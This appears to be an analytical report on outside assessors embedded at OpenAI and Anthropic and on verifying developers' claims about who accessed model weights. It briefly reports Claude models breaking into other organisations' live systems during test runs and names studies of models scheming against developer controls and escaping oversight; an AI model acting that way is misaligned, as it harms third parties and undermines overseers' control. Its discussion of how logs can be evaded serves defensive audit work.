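OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate task: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

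| Assessor | Question | Agreed access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert their developers' controls, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside a model as it trains? | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses with its own platform |
| METR | Did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of the model at different stages, its training and test records, and monitoring records for that run |
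| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

The agreements restrict conversations with staff most tightly. OpenAI has approved a list of employees for Apollo to talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reports. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

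Attestation helps the public in one way, by turning an informal remark into a statement the company is answerable for. But an employee who isn't already on the list can't report a problem without OpenAI finding out about the conversation.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Von Arx's objection about Slack is strong because formal documents describe how a process should work, while messages between colleagues are more likely to mention that people have been bypassing it.

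Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

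Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will examine at least one such model, so they could find a serious problem and be unable to tell the public. They could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report and can also hear disputes about access. Transluce can therefore appeal above the managers it deals with, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance. By contrast, when a state refuses access, the IAEA can take the matter to 35 governments.

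Transluce describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but rightly concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised in September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

A narrow scope can be acceptable, as the talks over Resende showed. Apollo's task is usefully specific, and it has a valuable right to publish the limits on its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. The weakness is that OpenAI makes the final decision on what assessors may open while they work. An IAEA inspector who finds an unexplained pipe can ask where it goes, and a refusal has consequences. If Transluce finds something comparable and OpenAI refuses to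 explain it, Transluce can only report the refusal.

### What METR read at Anthropic

By early December, the only substantial results had come from METR's work at Anthropic. On 5 November, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and METR also interviewed employees (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR calls the work a "high-access" assessment. Most of the 11 weeks had passed before Anthropic announced its arrangement for the six embedded staff, so the assessment is not a clean test of that arrangement.

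METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep rivals from using its confidential details to speed up their own work. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

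Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor would probably want evidence of how a company has doubled its pace. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both quite uncertain about how to put it together. An outside expert might interpret it differently but can't see it. The IAEA's public report on North Korea's plutonium had a similar gap, though the physical evidence supported one conclusion fairly clearly.

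### Which redaction rules applied

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whether or not it belonged to a predefined category. The redactions did not follow the terms announced three weeks earlier. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

METR worked under at least two other sets of terms in 2026. In a pilot earlier in the year, several companies each provided their most capable internal model and a wide range of non-public information. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report on each company. The companies then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

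The other terms applied to a lighter review that METR published on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had agreed to the work before the announcement and read only the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review.

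| Work | What METR could see | What a company could keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with several companies, February to March | Internal models and non-public information about their abilities, use and monitoring | Any non-public information it didn't approve |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | The internal Risk Report | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Research-speed assessment, 5 November | The private Risk Report, other internal data, staff interviews | Any non-public information |
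| Terms for the six embedded staff, announced 15 October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Information in predefined categories, as Anthropic interprets them |

On paper, the October terms are the best of these for the public, because METR can publish a finding unless Anthropic can place it in a category that permits redaction. Broad categories would reduce that advantage. If one covers anything that might help a competitor, for example, Anthropic could repeat most of the November redactions.

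Anthropic's formal powers are also a poor predictor of how much it redacted. It had a veto over the misalignment review but asked for no redactions. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback, and none to its conclusions. In the November assessment, Anthropic had no veto over the conclusions but redacted most of the best evidence, most likely because METR had seen far more that was worth redacting. A reviewer with deeper access may therefore reach a better-founded opinion but be able to publish less of the evidence for it.

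The published reviews can't tell anyone how often a company would use a veto, because a vetoed review wouldn't appear among them.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The work on the August Risk Report offers a rare chance to compare what a developer told the public with what it wrote in private. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the claim at the time in similar terms.

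The private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private report's figures to derive a speed-up of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

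The public statement was technically correct, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a project that would take a year without AI takes six months at a factor of 2, and only about three days longer at 1.97. A reader who heard only "significantly faster" and "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3, at which the project takes more than nine months. PNC's announcement about its plutonium plant at Tokai had the same defect, since "below 10 kg" was probably true but did not rule out enough plutonium for a bomb.

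The public wording also omitted the uncertainty. If the central estimate were 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the chance that the true factor is above 2 would be about 44%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a safe summary.

METR's headline result of "twice as fast" in November compares the growth of Anthropic's model capabilities with the growth a year earlier. The August factor compares research that uses AI with the same research without it. The two numbers are close but measure different things, so the November result doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong.

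In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had seen private material, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

This one comparison shows that a developer's summary can be accurate and still lead readers to underestimate a figure, and that a reviewer with the fuller version can catch this. It doesn't show how often that happens, since METR had no reason to point out passages where the two versions matched. It also doesn't show an intent to mislead. Anthropic could have redacted the private wording and the 1.97, but it allowed METR to publish them.

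Anthropic also wrote the private report. METR had other internal data to compare it with, but the published comparison is between a short summary and a longer one. Inspectors in South Africa went further by checking the Z plant's accounts against its operating records. To do the same at Anthropic, METR would have had to publish its own recalculation from the underlying measurements, which is the kind of evidence Anthropic redacted.

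### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in response to Amodei's essay, a month before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges flatly rejected the idea that METR was a meaningful check, objecting that it was too close to Anthropic, that it had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

METR itself has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest.

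Under Anthropic's test of independence, which is mainly about money, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely passes. It is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though Chan and Huamani note that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In August METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it could survive losing any one company's goodwill. Neither the test nor METR's funding addresses Gyges's complaint about friendships.

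METR's record is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR (2026) especially criticized a survey of how staff used the models, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In the November review, METR disagreed with Anthropic again, over the early-warning threshold. These disagreements were substantive and published under the company's scrutiny, but they can't show whether METR would be as blunt if its findings threatened to stop a product launch or Anthropic's planned stock market flotation.

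The objection about staffing has held up well. Six people are now trying to understand a company whose AI systems do much of its work, and METR has taken on assessments at OpenAI too. By comparison, Iran's 2015 deal provided for 130 to 150 designated inspectors for one country's nuclear programme. METR's new funding should help, but building a team of experienced assessors will take time.

Gyges is also right that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and Anthropic has since repeated the comparison, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. After Gyges wrote, Anthropic promised not to veto findings. That promise protects what METR publishes while it is inside the company but doesn't guarantee that METR will stay there. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the power to request an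 outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. By 15 December 2026, it aims to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, covering who pays for them, what they can see and how they stay independent. Legal powers would address revocation more directly than any promise from the company.

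Revocable access is still worth having. North Korea could have refused swipe sampling, yet the samples proved useful. Gyges's suggestion that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight goes beyond the evidence. An assessor that has published two unwelcome reviews of a company in six months is a real but limited check on it.

### No test of weight protection

The METR reviews described here concerned the speed of research and the behaviour of models. None set out to check who could access Anthropic's model weights. Mowshowitz noted that the August Risk Report concentrated on autonomous behaviour, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and thought it odd that the core threats left out cyber risks. The four tasks at OpenAI concern how models behave and whether the company would notice misbehaviour.

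METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no title about protecting weights. The nearest entry is from March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents, along with some related security systems. The tests concerned whether Anthropic could keep control of its own agents. A good result would be little evidence about whether a cloud engineer could copy the weights undetected.

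Assessors can add to the problem. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights, EconoTimes reported. If a developer granted that access, a declaration that listed only employees would be incomplete, because the assessors could also reach the weights.

In one respect, weight protection should be easier to assess than the questions METR has tackled so far. Anthropic claims that nobody reaches the weights without a second person's approval. A single log entry showing unapproved access would contradict that claim, and an assessor could find the entry without first settling how dangerous the model is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and no settled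 method exists for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Her argument is persuasive for that kind of risk, but it applies less to a claim as definite as Anthropic's.

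## Testing weight-access records for correctness and completeness

A reviewer can use a developer's own records to check much of what the developer declares about access to its weights, such as whether a second person approved each listed access. To find accesses missing from the list, the reviewer needs evidence from another source.

Any count in such a declaration also depends on what the developer included. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents in which a model had got into another organisation's live systems without permission. In September, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth. If the fourth was among the 141,006 runs, the review missed it. If it wasn't, the count of three could be right for those runs but too low as a total for all such incidents.

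### Six kinds of record

When a person or a program opens a weights file, several systems can each record part of what happened.

| Record | What an entry shows | Who usually controls it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Which account logged in, and what it may open | The developer | Someone using another person's account |
| Approvals | Who asked for access, why, and who agreed | The developer | Access outside the approval system, such as an emergency override |
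| Key use | When a system released the key that decrypts the weights | The developer or its cloud provider | Later use of a copy that is already decrypted |
| Storage reads | Which account read which file, and when | The cloud provider runs the software; the developer chooses the settings | Copies in other stores |
| Network transfers | How much data went from one machine to another | The developer inside its own systems; the provider at the edge of the data centre | What the data contained |
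| Building entry | Who used a badge at a door, and who appeared on camera | The developer for offices; the provider for data centres | Anyone working remotely |

Anyone who can switch off or edit a record can hide an access, and control is often shared. Amazon runs CloudTrail, its logging service for cloud customers, on its own machines, but according to its documentation, the service doesn't record reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns that on. A reviewer therefore has to check the settings, and when they last changed, before concluding from a month without entries that nobody read the files.

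Even a perfect record of who opened a file doesn't show what they did with it. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 confidential documents about its AI computing systems. Prosecutors said he used his authorised access to move them to a personal cloud account, according to eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case*. OECD's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets; Economic Espionage Charges Overturned* (2026) reports that a judge later overturned his convictions for economic espionage, but the conviction for stealing trade secrets stands. Ding took documents rather than weights, but a list of who had opened those documents would have shown only permitted access, not the transfers that were evidence of theft.

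The list of people with access can also be incomplete. In April 2026 a small group in a private online forum was reportedly using Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to selected testers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release, and the press made this public. The group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. Using a model is much less serious than having its weights, but a declaration that covered only Anthropic's own staff would have missed these users. For weights, a reviewer would want a list of every place that holds a copy, including backups and partners' machines, before looking at any log.

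### RAND's security levels

No set of records will expose every thief, so a claim about weight protection should specify which attackers it covers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
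|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level organisations, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

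Anthropic's 2025 standard is closest to SL3 because it is meant to protect against criminal groups and most insiders. But it excludes sophisticated insiders, while RAND lists insiders among the SL3 threats without distinguishing them by skill. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended protection from about SL2 to SL4, with the highest level for models that could automate AI research. These were recommendations for models with particular abilities, not a claim that Google had reached SL4.

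A developer can't demonstrate any of these levels by producing a log that shows no thefts, because a company that missed a theft would have the same log as a well-defended one. A reviewer can use the levels to decide how far to trust the people who keep the records. At SL2, it is reasonable to assume that the staff who run the logs are honest. From SL3 upwards, one of them might be the thief, so the records have to be reliable even if their own administrators try to falsify them.

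### Why copying leaves no shortage

Because copying leaves the original in place, a plutonium-style balance for weights comes out at zero whether or not someone has taken a copy.

Ding's case gives an idea of how long detection can take when the originals stay in place, since Google still had every document he had taken. Michigan Public's *Chinese national arrested and charged with stealing AI trade secrets from Google* (2024) reports, citing court papers, that the company detected him trying to upload more files in December 2023. That was 19 months after the copying described by prosecutors began and about eight months after it ended. By comparison, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium within one month.

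Other parts of AI do allow a balance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one for computing time. A data centre keeps a register of what its AI chips have been doing, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. They then check whether the unverified chip-hours would have been enough to train a forbidden model. Suppose 10,000 chips run for a 30-day month, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, 360,000 are left, and a training run that needs a million can't have taken place there that month. This works because a chip that spends an hour on secret training can't spend the same hour on declared work, whereas reading a file uses up nothing comparable.

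A developer can balance the data leaving the store against the data arriving at approved machines. Suppose the developer's servers load a one-terabyte model 1,000 times in a month. The store should have sent 1,000 terabytes, and the approved machines should have received them. One stolen copy would add one terabyte, or 0.1%. Failed transfers, repeats and differences in how the two systems count data could easily add up to more than that. The error in the monthly total could then hide a theft, as it could in the yearly plutonium balance at Rokkasho.

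The sum is more useful at the edge of the data centre, where a terabyte going out is much easier to notice because most of a chatbot's output is text, which takes up very little space compared with weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar way to track every running copy of a model, using strong security to stop the weights leaving a data centre and then monitoring that data centre closely. This would be hard for some developers because they run the same model in many places and move new versions between them all the time.

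### Comparing records that different parties keep

Financial auditors already have a rule for this problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard AS 1105 requires auditors who rely on information a company produced to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. They must also consider whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. If an AI developer reported only that 40 people accessed the weights last quarter, that would probably not be precise or detailed enough for a security audit.

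Tests for correctness and completeness run in opposite directions. An auditor checks whether the sales in a company's ledger are real by picking entries and looking for their shipping documents. The auditor checks whether any sales are missing by starting with the shipping documents and looking for each one in the ledger.

Suppose people and programs opened a developer's weights 10,040 times in a quarter, and the developer's log contains 10,000 of those accesses. A reviewer picks 300 entries from the log and checks every one against its approval. The chance of finding any of the 40 missing accesses is zero, and it would still be zero if the reviewer checked all 10,000. Now suppose the cloud provider has its own complete record of storage reads. The reviewer picks 300 reads from that and looks for each in the developer's log. By the sampling formula used for cans of plutonium, the chance of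 picking at least one of the 40 is

1 − (1 − 300/10,040)^40 ≈ 0.70

and about 725 reads would raise it to 95%.

When both records are electronic, there is little reason to sample, because a computer can compare all 10,040 reads with the log and list the 40 that don't match. Sampling is for the steps that take a person's time, such as asking an approver whether they remember a request and why they agreed to it.

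Complete matching matters more for weights than for plutonium, because a thief may need to access them only once. In the store of one-kilogram cans, a thief had to empty at least eight to get a significant quantity. If only one read is missing from the log, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Limiting the size of each transfer improves these odds. If no transfer can exceed one gigabyte, stealing a terabyte takes 1,000 transfers. In a record of 100,000 transfers, a sample of 300 then has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the thief's, though the reviewer still has to recognise it as suspicious.

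Forty weight reads with no matching approval wouldn't prove a theft, because two systems' clocks may disagree, a program may retry a failed read, or one approval may cover a hundred reads by the same job. Someone has to explain each unmatched read. This is easier than explaining the plutonium discrepancies at Tokai, where much of the uncertainty came from measurement and nobody could identify the specific material that was missing. Each read is a discrete event with a time and an account attached, so a developer has less excuse than a plutonium plant for leaving discrepancies unexplained.

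The comparison also depends on the two records being separate. If the provider stores its record in an account that the developer's administrators can edit, one person could delete an access from both records. A reviewer should therefore get the provider's record directly from the provider. Similarly, an amendment to the American audit standard adopted in 2024 requires auditors to consider whether a company could have changed electronic information that it received from outside and passed on to them.

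Cloud providers aren't neutral either. Amazon and Google both host Anthropic's models and have invested in the company, and neither would be eager to disclose that one of its engineers had copied the weights. The developer and the cloud provider each have records that are probably least reliable about their own staff, which is a good reason to want both sets.

Some developers have no outside host. Google, for example, runs its models largely in its own data centres, so it owns both the storage record and the access log. A separate team inside the company could keep one of them, but it would answer to the same management. Scher and Thiergart, writing about agreements between governments, point out that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking a wide range of claims. An engineer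 who knows about an unlogged server could provide evidence that the company can't edit.

Inspectors in South Africa could also check the plant's operating records against the uranium. A reviewer of weight-access records has no equivalent physical check, so they have to rely more on whether separate records agree.

### Accesses arranged by the reviewer

A reviewer who can't get a second record to compare with the developer's log can create a small one. The reviewer arranges some accesses, writes down the time and account for each, and later checks whether they appear in the log. The test doesn't require giving the reviewer the weights. An employee can open the file while the reviewer watches, or the developer can keep a dummy file in the same store under the same protections.

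Suppose a faulty log loses 5% of accesses at random. The chance that all 60 of the reviewer's test accesses appear anyway is 0.95^60, or just under 5%, so the tests would expose the fault about 95% of the time. That makes them worthwhile, since they would take perhaps a few days. Smaller losses are harder to detect. The log in the earlier example had lost 40 of 10,040 accesses, or 0.4%. If those losses were random, 60 tests would catch the problem only about 21% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 750 tests.

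If all 60 tests appear in the log, the reviewer can say that it probably misses no more than about 5% of accesses of the kind tested. Sixty tests by ordinary employees on the main store wouldn't cover backups, automated jobs or emergency accounts. It would be better to spread the tests across all of these, on dates the developer doesn't know in advance, even though that leaves fewer tests for each.

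These percentages apply only to accidental losses. Someone who copies the weights and then deletes their own entries will leave the reviewer's 60 entries intact, and increasing that number to 6,000 would not reveal the deletion. The tests can detect deliberate concealment only if the thief was careless, for instance by switching off recording on a whole server that the reviewer happened to include.

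Concealment is a realistic worry. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former researcher over trade secrets about its model Grok. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that he admitted in writing that he stole them and tried to cover his tracks. This is one side's account and doesn't show that he altered a log, but it suggests that reviewers shouldn't assume entries are missing by chance.

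### Tamper-evident logs

A tamper-evident log is a well-established defence against later deletion. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash of the entry before it, so changing or removing entry 5,000 changes every hash from that point on. If the developer sends the latest hash to an outside reviewer every hour, the reviewer can recalculate the chain months later and check whether the hashes still match.

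The reviewer needs to hold a copy of the latest hash from the access log's hash chain. Otherwise, an administrator could delete an entry, recalculate every later hash and present a chain that looks intact. The developer can hand over the hash without revealing who opened what, because the reviewer can't work out the log's contents from it. Nuclear plants with mailbox declarations similarly submit accounts that they can't take back, although the IAEA can read those.

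*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges a log's hashes in a tree instead of a simple chain. A reviewer can then use about 14 hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, without reading the other entries. This would suit a developer willing to show records of particular accesses but not its whole log.

Hashing cannot reveal an access that the software never recorded. If recording was off on one server, the chain from the other servers will still be intact and the hashes will match. Someone with enough control over the log could also delete an entry before the next hash and leave no sign of it. With hourly hashes, they would have up to an hour to do so. If a thief used a colleague's account, the log will show the colleague's name and the hashes will still match.

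A tamper-evident log would reveal if someone had deleted the records of the 40 missing accesses after the hash was sent out, but if the software had never recorded them, the reviewer would still need the cloud provider's record. An unalterable log therefore addresses one question about correctness and only a small part of the question about completeness.

### Anthropic's statement after the Cathedral intrusion

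In October 2026, two leading developers had to tell the public whether anyone had reached their model weights. One was Anthropic, after Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up, got into some of its internal systems through other companies' business software. Cathedral's AI agents found a way in after less than 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salaries and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that they had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

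The denial is probably true, and an outsider can reach that conclusion without trusting Anthropic. Cathedral sells security tools, so it had an obvious interest in a dramatic result, and access to weights would have been far more dramatic than access to salaries. Yet its draft report described no access to weights.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about what Cathedral did, so the matter remains unsettled. Anthropic accused Cathedral of failing to disclose the full extent of its activity, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. To make that accusation, Anthropic must have compared Cathedral's account with another record and found what it took to be evidence of actions that Cathedral left out.

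An outside reviewer should also make the reverse comparison, checking whether each action in the logs of Cathedral's agents appears in Anthropic's records. Cathedral had unintentionally carried out a large set of test accesses. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access that day, according to a summary of The Washington Post's reporting in 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic may have recorded all of the activity and flagged only part of it, or it may have had no record of the rest. How far anyone should rely on its logs depends heavily on which of these happened.

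Even a perfect match would mainly concern business systems. To support the statement about weights, Anthropic would have to show that those systems had no route to the weights, or that nobody used one. The IT systems need the closest review because a company may manage staff accounts through them. The reviewer would want the storage and key records for the whole period, preferably from the cloud providers, with every read matched to an approved job. Anthropic also said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws. This claim is harder to check because the reviewer has no log from another intruder to compare with Anthropic's records.

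### OpenAI's statement after the arrest

On 13 October the FBI announced that it had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said the same day that it had "no indications" that he had "inappropriately" opened or taken model weights, customer data or source code (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). He pleaded not guilty on 6 November (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*).

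OpenAI's wording is more cautious than Anthropic's. It covers one person and what the company had found "at this time", while the investigation was still under way. The word "inappropriately" also doesn't rule out access that his job allowed. The IAEA has good reasons for preferring "no indication" to "none", and OpenAI was sensible to do the same. But how reassuring "no indications" is depends on how thorough the search was, and OpenAI didn't describe that in its post.

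| | Anthropic and Cathedral | OpenAI and the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Period to search | From Cathedral's first attempt until Anthropic closed the route | From July 2025, when he joined, until OpenAI cut off his access |
| Accounts to search | Any that the agents used or could have used | His own, and any others he could have used |
| Records from outside the company | Cathedral's logs; the cloud providers' storage records | The cloud providers' storage and transfer records |
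| Hardest question | Could the systems Cathedral entered lead to the weights? | Were the accesses his job allowed all for his job? |

An outsider would need to know how long OpenAI keeps detailed storage records. The engineer had worked there for about 15 months. If the company kept those records for only three months, for example, "no indications" would cover a fifth of that time. OpenAI may well keep them for longer.

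The physical evidence shows why a list of permissions is a poor substitute for a record of what happened. Prosecutors say the engineer had no authority to enter the conference room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that camera footage showed him near it on several dates before OpenAI found the device on 30 September. Prosecutors allege that he went in on 5 October and looked behind the television. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. That may be a little harsh, since OpenAI was coordinating with the FBI by then and didn't want to disrupt the investigation. A list of people allowed into the room would not have shown the alleged entry.

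The evidence was still incomplete in late November, when a judge allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors objected that the defence had no basis for assuming their investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

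### Mistaken, or lying?

Unlike Iraq and North Korea, both companies were the injured party. A developer normally wants to know if someone has taken its weights, and will look for evidence that a guilty government would try to destroy. It has much less reason to want the public to know, because a theft would embarrass it in front of customers, investors and regulators. Outsiders also wouldn't notice anything missing, since copying the weights leaves the originals in place.

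A competent outside reviewer who is checking whether Anthropic or OpenAI has overlooked something could work mostly from the company's own records, test them with accesses arranged for the purpose, and compare them with the cloud provider's. But if the concern is that the company might be hiding a theft, the reviewer can't rely on it to choose the records, the dates or the list of places where weights are stored.

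In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in their four assurance levels for audits of AI companies, which would cover risks including model theft. Auditors rely more heavily on what the company gives them at the lower levels, and can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible and recommended the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

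On that scale, nobody could yet have given the public full assurance about either October statement, but both companies could have told outsiders more than they did. OpenAI, for example, could say which months and accounts it searched, which kinds of records it used, and whether anyone outside the company keeps a copy of those records. It could do so without revealing anything important about how it protects the weights.

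## How much access a check of weight protection needs

A fuller statement from OpenAI or Anthropic in October would still have been the company's own account. To test a claim about who can access the weights, an outside reviewer has to see some of the evidence directly. But anything the reviewer sees could leak, so the company and the reviewer both need to know what the reviewer can check with each kind of access.

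### Five kinds of access

| Access | False statements it could expose | False statements it would miss | Cost in secrecy and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-prepared summary | Figures that contradict each other, an earlier report or public facts | Any false figure that fits with the rest | Very little |
| Raw log samples that the reviewer chooses | Claims that every logged access had approval, or came from someone on the list | Claims that hide unlogged accesses, or people who could read the weights but haven't | Names, machines and working patterns |
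| The reviewer's own queries on company premises | Lists that omit administrators or automated accounts | Claims about copies on systems the queries don't reach | The reviewer learns how the defences fit together |
| Continuous feeds from independent instruments | Claims that permissions didn't change between visits, or that no large transfer took place | Claims that hide slow copying, or copying where there is no instrument | New equipment in a secure area, which an attacker might exploit |
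| Unannounced visits and authorised security testing | Claims that nobody else can get in, or that the equipment list is complete | Claims that hide routes the testers don't try | Testers may leave knowing an attack that works |

A reviewer checking a claim about who can read the weights gains most by moving from log samples to running their own queries. Logs record only the people who have read the weights, so they can miss others who have permission. Suppose 60 people have permission, the developer lists 50 of them, and the only people who read the weights last quarter were 35 of those listed. Every log entry will match the list, even though the list omits ten people. The reviewer can find those ten by querying the permissions directly.

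Continuous feeds are the least developed of the five. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. Cloud providers already keep billing records that cover chip use and network traffic, so reviewers could use those now. Chips that reliably meter their own computing would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Both methods measure computing more than file access, so a meter on the data centre's outgoing lines would probably be more useful for checking weight protection.

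Ansari also argues that such instruments need to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's do, but don't have to make it impossible. That is a more realistic standard for equipment in the developer's own building.

Security testing can expose weaknesses that don't appear in any record. At the third of its five security levels, RAND recommends giving an elite outside team the system's design and code and an employee's login, so that the team can try what a dishonest employee might. If the testers reach the weights, the claim that nobody else can get in is false. If they fail, the result depends heavily on their skill and how long they had. An unannounced visit to a data centre can reveal an unlisted server, but not what someone copied from it last month.

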